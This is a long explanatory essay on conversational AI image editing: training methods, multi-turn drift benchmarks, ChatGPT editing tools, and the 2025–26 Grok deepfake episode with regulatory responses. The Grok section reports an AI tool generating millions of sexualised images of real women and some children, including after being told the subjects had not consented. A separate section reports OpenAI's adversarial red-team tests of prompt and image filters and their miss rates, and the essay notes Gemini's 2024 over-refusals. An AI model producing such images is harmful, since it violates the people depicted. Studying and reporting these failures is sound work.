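Given a single prompt, such as *make it late autumn*, the model changes leaves, light and shadows together. Even *InstructPix2Pix* (Brooks, Holynski and Efros, 2022), an early editing model, added wind ripples when it added boats to a photograph of a lake, and added a reflection along with a new skyline. The user doesn't need masks, but has to decide in advance which details matter and put them in the prompt, such as how bare the tree is, whether the lawn is wet and whether the people wear coats. The model chooses any details the prompt leaves out, and it also redraws the house and the faces.

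In a conversation, the user can start with the short prompt and then type *fewer leaves on the tree*, *keep the lawn green* and *give them coats*. They can correct what looks wrong instead of having to foresee every detail. But every correction redraws the picture, so a later one may spoil something the user already liked. In *ChatGPT Images 2.5 is out*, TechRadar's reviewer describes having worked this way and usually giving up and starting again after several failed corrections.

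### How a network learned to follow instructions

Earlier text-based editing methods needed a description of the finished picture. To take a hat off a puppy, the user had to describe the puppy without it and everything around the puppy that should stay. An instruction such as *remove the hat* describes only the change. *Diffusion Model-Based Image Editing* (2024), a survey, credits InstructPix2Pix as the first study to train a model on such instructions.

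Training a model to edit pictures from instructions was hard because the web has many captioned pictures but few examples that combine a picture, an instruction and the edited result. Brooks and colleagues generated such examples with a language model and an image generator.

To train InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits pictures from written instructions, researchers began with text alone. They took 700 captions of pictures from the web and wrote an instruction and a new caption for each by hand. *Misty Morning*, for example, got the instruction *make it afternoon* and became *Misty Afternoon*. They trained GPT-3 further on these examples, and it then wrote instructions and new captions for 454,445 other captions. Given *photograph of a girl riding a horse*, it could propose *have her ride a dragon* and the matching caption.

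Stable Diffusion then generated a picture from each caption. The two pictures could show different girls in different fields, and a network trained on such pairs would learn to replace the picture instead of editing it. Brooks and colleagues therefore used a method called Prompt-to-Prompt, which reuses the first picture's attention weights for part of the second picture's denoising. These weights are the numbers that tie each position in the picture to a word. The right share of denoising depends on the edit, since swapping a horse for a dragon changes more of the layout than swapping morning for afternoon. So they generated 100 pairs of pictures for each pair of captions, with the share set at random between 10% and 90%, and used CLIP to keep the pairs whose pictures differed in roughly the way the captions did.

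Finally, they trained Stable Diffusion further on the results. The network now received the original picture, a noisy version of the edited picture, and the instruction in place of a caption. It learned to estimate the noise.

Editing pulls in two directions, towards the instruction and towards the original, so Brooks and colleagues gave each its own guidance strength:

estimate = e(nothing) + s₁ × [e(picture) − e(nothing)] + s₂ × [e(picture, instruction) − e(picture)]

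Here e is the network's noise estimate given the inputs in brackets. Suppose that for one pixel it is 0.50 with no inputs, 0.60 with the picture, and 0.62 with the picture and the instruction. With s₁ = 1.5 and s₂ = 7.5, the result is 0.50 + 1.5 × 0.10 + 7.5 × 0.02 = 0.80. Raising s₁ keeps more of the original's structure, and raising s₂ makes the edit stronger. Values of 1 to 1.5 for s₁ and 5 to 10 for s₂ usually worked best, but Brooks and colleagues adjusted them for each picture.

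The finished model could change seasons, weather, materials and artistic styles in real photographs within seconds, although it had trained only on generated images. It could not change the viewpoint, had trouble with counting and with instructions such as *swap their positions*, and sometimes changed far more than the user asked for. Brooks and colleagues trace some of these faults to Stable Diffusion and Prompt-to-Prompt, which produced the training pictures and had the same trouble with numbers and positions.

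The link with language models therefore goes beyond the shared text box. GPT-3 wrote nearly all the instructions, and Brooks and colleagues say that work on teaching language models to follow instructions inspired their goal.

### Editing with the whole conversation in view

InstructPix2Pix took one picture and one sentence as input. A user could run it repeatedly, but each run used only the latest picture and the new instruction. *MTEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this step-wise editing and contrasts it with context-aware editing, in which the model also uses the earlier pictures and instructions.

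They describe three situations in which a model needs the editing history. A rule may apply to all later edits, as when the user says at the start that everything added to a room should be silver. An instruction may refer to an earlier edit, as in *the lamp you added*. Or an instruction may be too short to understand alone, as when a user asks for longer flower stems and then types *a bit more*. A model that receives only the latest picture and those three words cannot tell that the user wants even longer stems.

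Chen and colleagues gave a model the history as one sequence of alternating pictures and instructions. Attention lets the new picture draw on everything before it, and position numbers mark which turn each token belongs to. A chatbot handles a transcript in a similar way, except that this model makes each new picture by denoising. A longer history requires more computation. At 4,096 tokens a picture, the eighth edit has to compare its tokens with those of nine pictures (the original, seven earlier results and itself). That is about 151 million pairs in each layer, compared with 17 million for one picture alone, but the software can store its calculations for the earlier turns and reuse them.

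According to OpenAI's developer guide, ChatGPT's chat model can instead choose whether to have the image model draw something new or edit a picture already in the conversation, and developers can force either choice. A language model with the conversation in its context can thus decide what *it* refers to in *now make it look realistic*.

Current models use the history fairly well, but their results get worse with each turn. In the test with short follow-up instructions, a vision-language model scored how well each picture followed the request, out of 10. GPT-Image-2's score fell from 9.86 on the first turn to 7.72 on the fourth, and the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image fell from 9.74 to 6.42. The score of BAGEL, the open unified model from 2025, fell from 8.00 to 0.70.

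Google's Gemini Omni offers the same way of working for video.

### What people make

OpenAI's largest published study of how people use ChatGPT, by Chatterji, Deming and colleagues in 2025, sorted messages by topic. The share about images and other media rose from 2% in July 2024 to just over 7% a year later, with a spike in April 2025, just after GPT-4o image generation came out. Most of these messages asked for a picture. The category combines pictures made for work, such as company logos, with those made for fun.

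The features OpenAI promotes give a rough idea of what people use image generators for. When it introduced templates in September 2026, OpenAI gave flyers and product photos as examples of the most popular formats, and TechRadar found other templates for posters, logos and icons. OpenAI's announcement also promoted a prompt, then going viral, that shows users how they would have looked in the 1980s. In November OpenAI presented animated GIFs as a way to animate a brand's mascot. The reporter's own list in Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) also mixes commercial and playful uses, including football cards for a son's team, colouring pages for parties and logos.

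The article also describes how a friend of the reporter used ChatGPT to design a tattoo around an existing one. Given a photograph of her arm and a description, ChatGPT returned four designs, each shown on the arm, so she could choose between pictures instead of describing much of what she wanted. She asked for some parts to be lighter and circled the place where she wanted a specific change. She then asked for a design midway between versions, and ChatGPT produced it.

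### Is prompting still a skill?

In 2022 and 2023, users of image generators traded lists of words meant to improve the images, and some sold prompts. In 2023, Oppenlaender, Linder and Silvennoinen tested whether people recruited online could write good prompts without training. Participants could tell good prompts from bad ones and write rich descriptions, but they lacked the style vocabulary that the models of the time responded to. The researchers concluded that prompting was a skill people had to learn.

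The experiment by Jahani and colleagues, described earlier, suggests that people learn the skill quickly, since participants adapted to a better model within half an hour. However, their task was to copy a target picture, so they did not have to decide what the picture should be.

Both experiments used models that are now old, and neither tested conversational editing. Since then, developers have tried to make prompting skill unnecessary. A ChatGPT template starts from a basic prompt and asks the user for the details. TechRadar reports that the template for a product photo requests the photo, offers styles such as "Clean Studio" or "Editorial", and asks for a setting, so a novice doesn't need to know the names of styles. Users can also share a picture with its prompt, so that someone else can run the prompt with their own photograph. A language model often rewrites the prompt as well.

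OpenAI's guide for developers, *Image prompting*, still offers techniques and worked examples for both generating and editing images. A company that builds a model into a product has more reason to learn these techniques than someone who wants one birthday card, because the company's prompt may run thousands of times with nobody correcting the results.

The evidence therefore suggests that knowing the right words matters less than it did, but it has little bearing on judgement. In the autumn photograph, a photographer would see that the shadows are too short for November and a novice might not, though either could fix them with the same sentence. The photographer's advantage comes from experience with pictures, and a better model removes it only if it gets the shadows right the first time.

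### What a sentence leaves out

Some requests fail because the sentence does not contain enough information. A click on a picture of 1024 × 1024 pixels picks out one of 1,048,576 positions, whereas *on the left* narrows them down to about half. A screen can show 16.8 million colours, and *dark blue* covers a great many of them. Shapes are even harder to describe. Most people could draw the outline of a coat they have in mind faster than they could describe it, and OpenAI concedes that sometimes "the clearest way to explain an idea is by drawing it". Faces are an extreme example, because even a long description fits thousands of people. A reference photograph supplies the missing detail, but generators have often lost the likeness even with one. According to Axios, generators have long struggled to keep people and pets recognisable, and Images 2.5 is much better at it.

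Models also get some clear requests wrong. InstructPix2Pix struggled with *put two cups on the table and one on the chair*. By 2026 the hard cases had changed. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation*, OpenAI acknowledged in April that the model could struggle with angled, hidden or reversed surfaces, Rubik's cubes, and diagrams whose arrows must point at exactly the right part.

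Better training should help a model that mishandles a clear sentence. When a user asks only for "dark blue", training may improve the model's guess at the shade, but it can't supply the detail missing from the request.

### Why an edit disturbs the rest of the picture

When a generator edits a photograph, it usually redraws the whole picture, and its copies of the parts that should stay the same are imperfect. Willison gave an Images 2.5 model a line chart with the instruction to *add a raccoon scientist studying the chart thoughtfully*. The model returned the chart with a raccoon in a lab coat and also added a desk, a branded mug and three books with titles, which he had not asked for. The extra props are harmless, but moving a line in the chart by a few pixels would change the data, and the reader might not notice.

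Zhao, Zhuo and Elhoseiny (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing*, isolated the copying error by repeatedly telling models to *make everything unchanged*. The pictures still drifted a little further each time. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to training editing models on clean photographs. From the second turn on, the models edit their own output, which has small flaws that were absent from the training images, and they add more. After a few turns, the result can be coloured noise, broken structures or a different face.

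One remedy, from Meta's Emu Edit, copies back the original pixels wherever the new picture has hardly changed. It suits edits to one object, but a change of season alters nearly every pixel, so there is little to copy back. Zhao and colleagues instead trained the models on their own flawed output. They ran a photograph through the model several times with the instruction to change nothing, and then gave a student copy of the model the degraded version and a teacher copy the clean one. Both received the same editing instruction, and the student learned to match the teacher:

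loss = average of [student(degraded picture, instruction) − teacher(clean picture, instruction)]²

A second exercise trained the student to reproduce the degraded picture without adding more damage. Without this exercise, the model still completed long sequences but altered things nobody had mentioned, and its score on a test of single edits dropped from 4.49 to 3.88.

### Ten edits in a row

Older benchmarks were too short to measure this drift well. According to *ACEdit* (2026), most chain three to five edits, and only 9 of the 260 sequences in the longest benchmark, *Omni IIE Bench* (2026), reach ten. Even so, all the models compared in *Omni IIE Bench* preserved the background much less well over several turns than in a single edit.

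Zhao and colleagues built a longer test, LME-Bench, with 100 sequences of ten instructions each. In each sequence, six instructions change one object or attribute, and four change something about the whole picture, such as its style or light. GPT-4o scored each turn on how well the new picture followed the instruction and how consistent it was with the previous picture. A sequence counts as successful at a given turn only if every turn up to that point passed.

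| Model | Successful after 3 edits | After 5 | After 8 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 (2026) | 100% | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image (2025) | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (2025) | 67% | 66% | 63% | 56% |
| GPT-Image-1 (2025) | 82% | 48% | 9% | 1% |
| FireRed-Image-Edit (open) | 95% | 57% | 28% | 15% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base (open) | 92% | 52% | 29% | 12% |
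| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 (open) | 98% | 43% | 8% | 3% |

The open models decline faster than a constant error rate would predict. Qwen-Image-Edit passed about 99% of its first three edits (0.993³ ≈ 0.98), but only about 57% of those between the fifth and eighth turns (0.43 × 0.57³ ≈ 0.08). The final instructions never involved changes to the whole picture, so they should have been no harder, but by then the model was editing a worse image.

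The training method raised Qwen-Image-Edit's ten-turn success rate from 3% to 44%, and the other two open models reached 52% and 38%. Part of this gain may be specific to the test, because GPT-4o was also used during training to choose which versions of the model to keep, based on a separate set of pictures.

GPT-Image-2's 96% depends on comparing each picture with the previous one, so it doesn't show that the problem is solved. A face that changes slightly with each edit can pass ten such comparisons and end up as someone else's. Chen and colleagues compared each result with the original photograph and all the instructions so far. Their test has 100 sequences of eight edits, and they used Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus to give each result two marks out of 10. If either mark falls below 6, all later marks in that sequence are set to zero.

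| Model | Follows the instruction, edit 1 | Edit 8 | Keeps the rest of the original, edit 1 | Edit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 9.75 | 8.83 | 9.79 | 7.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | 9.65 | 7.99 | 9.58 | 6.80 |
| Qwen-Image-MTEdit | 9.74 | 7.45 | 9.54 | 6.42 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 9.02 | 7.11 | 8.72 | 5.81 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 9.30 | 6.87 | 9.43 | 5.56 |
| BAGEL | 8.69 | 1.60 | 9.14 | 1.68 |

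Every model here lost more on preserving the original image than on following instructions, though BAGEL lost most of its score on both. GPT-Image-2's visual quality score barely fell, from 4.22 to 4.17 out of 5. After eight edits, the user tends to have a clean, attractive picture that looks less like the photograph they uploaded.

Qwen-Image-Edit's results differ sharply between the two tests. On LME-Bench, only 8% of its sequences survived eight edits, and GPT-Image-2 was far ahead. In the second test the two models are almost level, and Qwen-Image-Edit's average of 6.87 on the eighth edit means that at least 69 of its 100 sequences had not yet failed. The second test compares each picture with the original instead of the previous picture, which can explain why GPT-Image-2 does worse on it, but not why Qwen-Image-Edit does so much better. The tests must also differ in how hard their instructions,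 pictures or judges' pass marks are. Chen and colleagues found that their judge and people ranked models similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for following instructions and 0.85 for keeping the original, which supports the order of the models more than the size of the gaps.

Chen and colleagues' own model, Qwen-Image-MTEdit, shows how much repeated editing depends on training data. They avoided drift in their training examples by having a commercial model draw four stages of an edit at once, as panels of one large picture, so that no stage was generated from an earlier one. Training on half a million of these sequences raised the score for the eighth edit from 3.17 to 7.45.

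OpenAI has released two versions since GPT-Image-2, and says that Images 2.5 follows instructions more reliably over several edits without degrading the picture. It had already promised edits that keep details intact in *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (December 2025).

### Drawing and pointing

Researchers looked early on for ways around the limits of words. The best-known method is ControlNet, which Zhang, Rao and Agrawala introduced in 2023. It lets the user of a diffusion model supply, along with the text, a picture that fixes the layout, such as an outline drawing, a map of distances from the camera or a posed stick figure.

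ControlNet keeps the original generator frozen and adds a trainable copy of half of it, which receives the control picture c. For one block of the network:

output = F(x) + Z₂(F′(x + Z₁(c)))

F is the frozen block, F′ is its copy, and Z₁ and Z₂ are small connecting layers whose weights all start at zero. The second term is zero at the beginning of training, so the generator works exactly as before and the untrained copy can't damage it. The connection can still learn because changing its weights changes the output. If Z₂ multiplies an input of 2 by a weight w, raising w from 0 to 0.01 raises the output from 0 to 0.02, which is enough to determine whether w should go up or down. Zhang and colleagues also deleted half of the prompts during training, so the copy had to learn to get the content from the control picture.

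With ControlNet, the owner of the July photograph could extract its outlines, ask for a house in late autumn and get the same roof and windows in the same places. The colours and faces would be new, because an outline does not contain them. ControlNet was a tool for enthusiasts and professionals, since the user had to install software, choose among kinds of control map and decide how strongly to apply each one.

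In 2026 OpenAI put simpler versions of the idea into ChatGPT. With Sketch, part of Images 2.5, the user draws with a mouse or finger, and ChatGPT adds a prompt to turn the doodle into a finished picture. An editing toolbar, which began to appear in August, lets users mark up a picture, remove its background, change its proportions or brush over something to erase it. They can also click on an object and attach a comment such as *change this to blue*. ChatGPT saves each edit as a separate file, so users can return to an earlier version if a correction goes wrong, which gives some protection against drift. Images 2.6 lets developers guide edits with marks on the picture. It can also produce SVG files, which store shapes instead of pixels, so a designer can open the result in a drawing program and move a line.

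### A lasting interface or an entry point

These additions support the view that language is only an entry point. People began with a text box because they could use it without training. When they wanted something exact, OpenAI gave them an eraser, a drawing pad, a resize menu and a version history, all familiar to Photoshop users. Adele Li, OpenAI's product lead for images, gave Axios a different reason, saying Sketch and the templates were meant to involve people more in creating, "rather than them being a passive force".

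But the tools that came back rely more on language. To leave a comment, the user clicks on the image and writes what to do. The eraser does not need an accurate outline, because the model infers what the user meant to remove. Sketch sends the user's drawing to the model with a prompt and accepts a bad drawing, whereas ControlNet expected a proper outline. None of these tools requires the user to paint a precise mask or adjust a colour curve, the tasks that took most of the skill in the July example.

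Whether people will still need tools for pointing and drawing depends on why words fail. If a model misplaces a cup whose position the user described exactly, a better model makes them unnecessary. But if the description leaves the position, shape or shade open, the tools will stay useful however good the model gets. An art director briefing an illustrator over the phone has the same trouble, and soon wants to send a drawing. People will most likely use words to say what should change, and point or draw to show where and in what shape.

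Professional editors may also keep their old programs because retouching a product photograph or a news picture can require the rest of the image to stay identical, pixel for pixel. The benchmarks show that generators still don't manage this over a series of edits. Editors can keep the rest unchanged by using a mask and a layer to paste the generated part into the original.

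## Sexual images of real people, and filters on requests

Conversational editing works on any photograph a user can upload, including one of somebody else. People made fake sexual pictures of real people long before they could type a request for one, but each fake took skill, which limited how many people made them and whom they targeted. Typing a request takes no such skill, though the request usually passes through a company's servers, where software can check it and block it.

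### From face swaps to a typed request

The face-swapping programs that spread in the late 2010s typically trained a network for each pair of people. One encoder compressed any face into a short list of numbers, and two decoders each learned to rebuild one person's face from those numbers. To make a fake, the user ran every frame of an existing video through the encoder and rebuilt the face with the victim's decoder. The result had the victim's features and the original performer's expression and angle.

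This took hundreds or thousands of pictures of the victim, a suitable video, a good graphics card, and hours or days of training. Famous people were the easiest victims because their pictures were easy to collect. One of the largest forums for such fakes, Mr. Deepfakes, hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, according to research at Stanford and the University of California, San Diego, cited in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

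An editing model needs only one photograph and a one-sentence request to make a sexual image of a real person, because it has learned from its training pictures what bodies and clothes look like and can invent whatever the photograph doesn't show. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* notes that ordinary photos posted online were enough for users to make these images with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. The requests were as plain as "put her in a bikini", according to a news story carried by LexisNexis.

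"Nudify" apps, which turn a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude, removed the need for skill before Grok did. But Imran Ahmed, chief executive of the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, told Conger and colleagues that no such tool had ever had Grok's distribution, ease of use or integration into a large platform. xAI owns the social network X, where Grok has an account that answers requests in public. Users did not have to find a special app, and other people saw the results at once.

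### Grok on X, December 2025 to January 2026

X introduced the editing feature on 29 December 2025, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Users could ask Grok to change a photograph of a real person, for example by removing clothes or altering the pose. Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about fourteen times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine days.

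Many of the requests were for sexual pictures of women, and some were for sexual pictures of children. The women included musicians, actresses, influencers and ordinary users of X. "I didn't give you my permission," one woman wrote on 5 January about a picture of herself. A day later X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said engagement was the highest in the company's history and did not mention the images.

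X first put the responsibility on users. At the start of January, its Safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 8 January (the 9th, according to The Independent), X limited image creation to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. On 14 January, it announced that nobody could use Grok's X account to make pictures of real people in revealing clothes.

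After that, Grok mostly stopped producing bikini pictures on X, though it still put women in other close-fitting clothes. The restriction covered only the account on X, and the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed real people, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. X took about two weeks to block most of the bikini requests, so the flood of images was avoidable even with a tool that lets people edit by typing.

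### Two estimates of scale

Conger and colleagues, reporters at *The New York Times*, analysed 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January. One AI model picked out images of women, another judged whether an image was sexual, and the newspaper checked a selection by hand. The reporters conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the posts were sexualised images of women, and 41% of 4.4 million is 1.8 million.

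The CCDH randomly sampled 20,000 of the images that Grok made in the eleven days from 29 December to 8 January. It classed an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in a fluid meant to look sexual. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 images met the definition. Applying that share to the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made in the period gives about 3 million sexualised images.

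The CCDH's figure is higher partly because it covers two more days and includes men and children. Its definition would also count Musk's picture of himself, so not all of the 3 million images were made without the subject's consent. Musk sued the CCDH in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. The newspaper's lower figure doesn't depend on the CCDH's work, and even at that rate of 200,000 images a day, Grok would have matched the number of videos on Mr. Deepfakes in about five hours, although videos take more work to make and those were probably more explicit.

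The estimate for children is less certain. The CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, or 0.5%, which scales up to about 23,000. Sampling error alone could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000, and mistakes about age add further uncertainty. The 23,000 figure is a central estimate, but Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports it as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. Some of the images may not meet the legal definition of abuse material, because the CCDH's definition of a sexualised image includes swimwear.

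### What regulators have done about Grok

Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations in January, and several countries banned Grok. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. In October Ofcom announced that its investigation had moved on to deciding whether X met its legal duties, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). By then X had fixed gaps in its age checks for pornography, so Ofcom narrowed the rest of the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints.

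IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered a June investigation that found explicit generated content still on the Grok platform. The News International cites Reuters' finding that Grok made sexualised images of people even when the user said those people had not consented. A filter that reads requests should easily catch such cases, since the user has stated the lack of consent.

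As of early December 2026, the European Commission was still investigating X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. Vergnolle found no assessment of Grok in X's three annual reports, and in one of them X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system, and that the Commission should stop platforms from choosing which of their services to assess.

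### Counting people instead of pictures

The Grok estimates are of images, and one person may appear in hundreds of them. The Agora Digital policy brief *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) covers victims in one group, members of the European Parliament. The researchers searched for the names of all 720 members on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography, leaked pictures or covert photographs of women. They found 50 members, including 46 women, or about one in six of the women in the Parliament.

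That total includes much more than finished pictures. Only eight members, all women, appeared in sexual fakes that were online at the time. For 37 members, search engines still listed a result, but the content could no longer be found and may never have existed. A member can fall into several categories. The audit also can't count pictures that don't carry the person's name, and it doesn't cover private individuals, whose names the researchers did not search.

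For 22 members, the researchers found "gateway" pages, which put a politician's biography or portrait next to a link to a nudify app. Such a page supplies both the source material and the tool, which a face-swapper once had to find separately. Shultz and colleagues also cite research by HateAid, in which 22% of women in politics who had experienced digital violence considered leaving political work altogether.

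### How a company can screen requests

Someone who ran a face-swapping program at home did not go through a company. A request to ChatGPT goes to OpenAI, and because the request is in ordinary language, a language model can check it before any image is made. A second model can then check any uploaded photograph and the finished picture.

For ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, OpenAI describes three checks. Text classifiers block requests that break OpenAI's rules before they reach the image model. A "safety reasoning model", which accepts both text and pictures, then examines everything the user supplied, and later examines the output before the user sees it. With Images 2.5, OpenAI added a combined analysis of the prompt and the uploaded picture. This matters for editing because each may look harmless alone. *Put her in a swimsuit* is an ordinary request for a cartoon character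 or a shop's own model, and a colleague's holiday photograph is ordinary too, but applying that prompt to that photograph could sexualize a real person.

OpenAI tested the Images 2.0 system with prompts written to produce forbidden pictures of every kind, including violent and sexual ones. It let the image model generate the pictures, had an AI grader judge each one ten times, and used the consensus as the verdict. It then worked out which of the forbidden pictures each check would have caught. Thinking mode produced so few forbidden pictures that OpenAI ran the prompts again to collect more.

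| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of those, caught by the check on images | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Of those, caught by the check on prompts | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Of those, caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Forbidden pictures missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Missed pictures as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

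Thinking mode and instant mode reach almost the same result in different ways. OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn a forbidden request into a safe one, so it drew less than a third as many forbidden pictures as instant mode. But the checks missed 12.5% of those pictures, compared with 3.9% in instant mode, probably because the model had already made the blatant requests safe, leaving borderline cases that are harder to recognise. The lower detection rate therefore doesn't make thinking mode less safe overall.

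The two checks evidently make mostly different mistakes, so running both is useful. In instant mode, the check on images missed 12.7% of the forbidden pictures and the check on prompts missed 22.8%. If their mistakes were unrelated, 2.9% (0.127 × 0.228) would get past both checks, and the measured figure was 3.9%. In thinking mode, the same calculation gives 12.0%, and the measured figure was 12.5%.

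### The results for Images 2.5

In September OpenAI tested its two Images 2.5 models, Sunburst and Flare, and the older Images 2.0 on the same set of adversarial prompts. The table shows the results for all categories combined and for sexual content.

| Prompts | Model | Harmless picture | Blocked | Forbidden picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| All | Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
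| All | Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |
| Sexual | Sunburst | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Sexual | Flare | 14.5% | 84.5% | 1.04% |
| Sexual | Images 2.0 | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% |

None of the differences in the last column is statistically significant, although the newer models look safer. OpenAI did not publish the number of sexual prompts, but the percentages are consistent with a set of 193. In that case, the three models let through one, two and four pictures, which is too few to rank them.

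About three quarters of all the adversarial prompts led to a harmless picture, but only 10% to 15% of the sexual ones did. For sexual content, protection in ChatGPT therefore depends almost entirely on the checks around the image model.

### What adversarial prompts can measure

OpenAI emphasises that these prompts do not resemble normal traffic, so the 1% failure rate does not apply to all of the 4 billion images that people were making each week in November. If one request in a million were like those in the test, about 40 forbidden pictures a week would reach users. If one in a thousand were, about 40,000 would. OpenAI has not published the share of such requests.

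The rate also depends on which prompts the testers chose. Images 2.0 in instant mode let through 0.87% in April, and the Images 2.0 baseline let through 1.64% on September's prompts. A fixed set of prompts is good for comparing two versions of a system, as OpenAI did in September, but it shows less about what happens when people respond to a refusal by trying something else. The results can also be wrong if the grader misses the same kind of picture as the checks do, because that picture is then counted as safe.

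The tests also don't show how often the checks block legitimate requests. All the prompts were meant to produce forbidden pictures, so a system that refused everything would get a perfect score. In 2024, for example, the image feature in Google's Gemini refused harmless prompts, an error these tests would not detect. A medical illustrator or a swimwear shop would notice wrongful refusals like these.

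xAI had the same opportunity to screen requests. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025, while an estimated 83.5 million people a month used Grok by the end of that year.

### Models that people run themselves

These checks are separate programs on the company's servers. When a developer publishes an image model's weights, as the makers of Stable Diffusion, FLUX and Qwen-Image have done, anyone can run the model on their own computer without sending requests to anyone else. The developer can include a filter with the download, but it can't see what people generate, close their accounts, or make them use the filter.

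The developer can still limit what the model learns, as OpenAI does by using classifiers to reduce explicit material in its training data. A model trained on few examples of something will draw it badly, but this is a weaker safeguard than inspecting each picture, and other people can train a published model further. OpenAI's results for sexual prompts suggest how much protection would be lost without the checks outside the model, although it did not publish what the image model would have drawn in the blocked cases.

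Refusals by ChatGPT or Grok may therefore push some determined users towards open models and the apps that other people build on them. Shultz and colleagues want EU rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models as well. Their audit did not examine which models the nudify apps run on, so it does not show how much of the abuse comes from published weights. Screening by large companies is still clearly useful, because the flood of Grok images came from a mass-market product, and many of its users would probably not have installed an image model to do the same thing.

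### The Take It Down Act

American law focuses on what happens after someone publishes an image. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, allows criminal penalties for people who post intimate images without consent, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). Since 19 May 2026, the Act has also required websites and apps that host users' material to give people a way to request removal, and to take down the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal rules and can seek penalties of up to $53,088 per violation (FTC, 2026).

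The FTC soon wrote to 12 companies that offer nudify tools, objecting that they appeared to have no process for victims to request the removal of images. It did not object to the tools themselves, and it said the letter was not a formal finding of a violation. A nudify service with a working process for removal requests might therefore satisfy this part of the Act.

The 48-hour deadline for platforms to remove a picture helps a person who knows about the picture and can find it. But at its early January rate, Grok would have posted another 400,000 sexualised images of women in that time. Rules on removing copies also suit photographs better than generated pictures, because anyone with the original photograph can make a new fake that is not identical to the old one.

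Britain has also set a 48-hour limit for removal, according to Shultz and colleagues. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against intimate images and deepfakes. EU law sets no fixed deadline for removal.

### The EU ban on nudification apps

The EU has gone further and banned some of the tools themselves. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act did not include the ban. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, added it in March 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links the ban to the outrage over Grok. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

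The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits companies from selling or offering an AI system whose purpose is to make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also prohibits systems for which such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, if the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A company can therefore break the law by offering a general chatbot with poor filters. The regulation's examples of safeguards include cleaned training data, refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, and detection of misuse, which are much the same layers as OpenAI's.

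The regulation is less clear about how well the filters must work. They must match the state of the art and either prevent the abuse or make it sufficiently less likely, but the regulation gives no percentage. It also allows for differences between providers that keep control of their system through a website and those that publish an open-source model. Once people misuse a published model, its developer's obligations depend on what is reasonable for that kind of release.

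The ban on use applies only to deployers who use a system in order to make such material, so accidental output does not count. The AI Act's 2024 definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so a private person who makes a fake nude of a classmate falls mainly under national criminal law.

The rules on intimate images apply only to realistic depictions of exposed intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, and exclude partly nude pictures that show neither. Many of the Grok bikini pictures that caused the outrage would therefore fall outside the ban unless they showed children and met the separate definition of abuse material. Lawmakers kept the rule narrow to leave room for virtual clothes fitting, medical images, art, and nude pictures the person has explicitly consented to.

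Providers who break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce it, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

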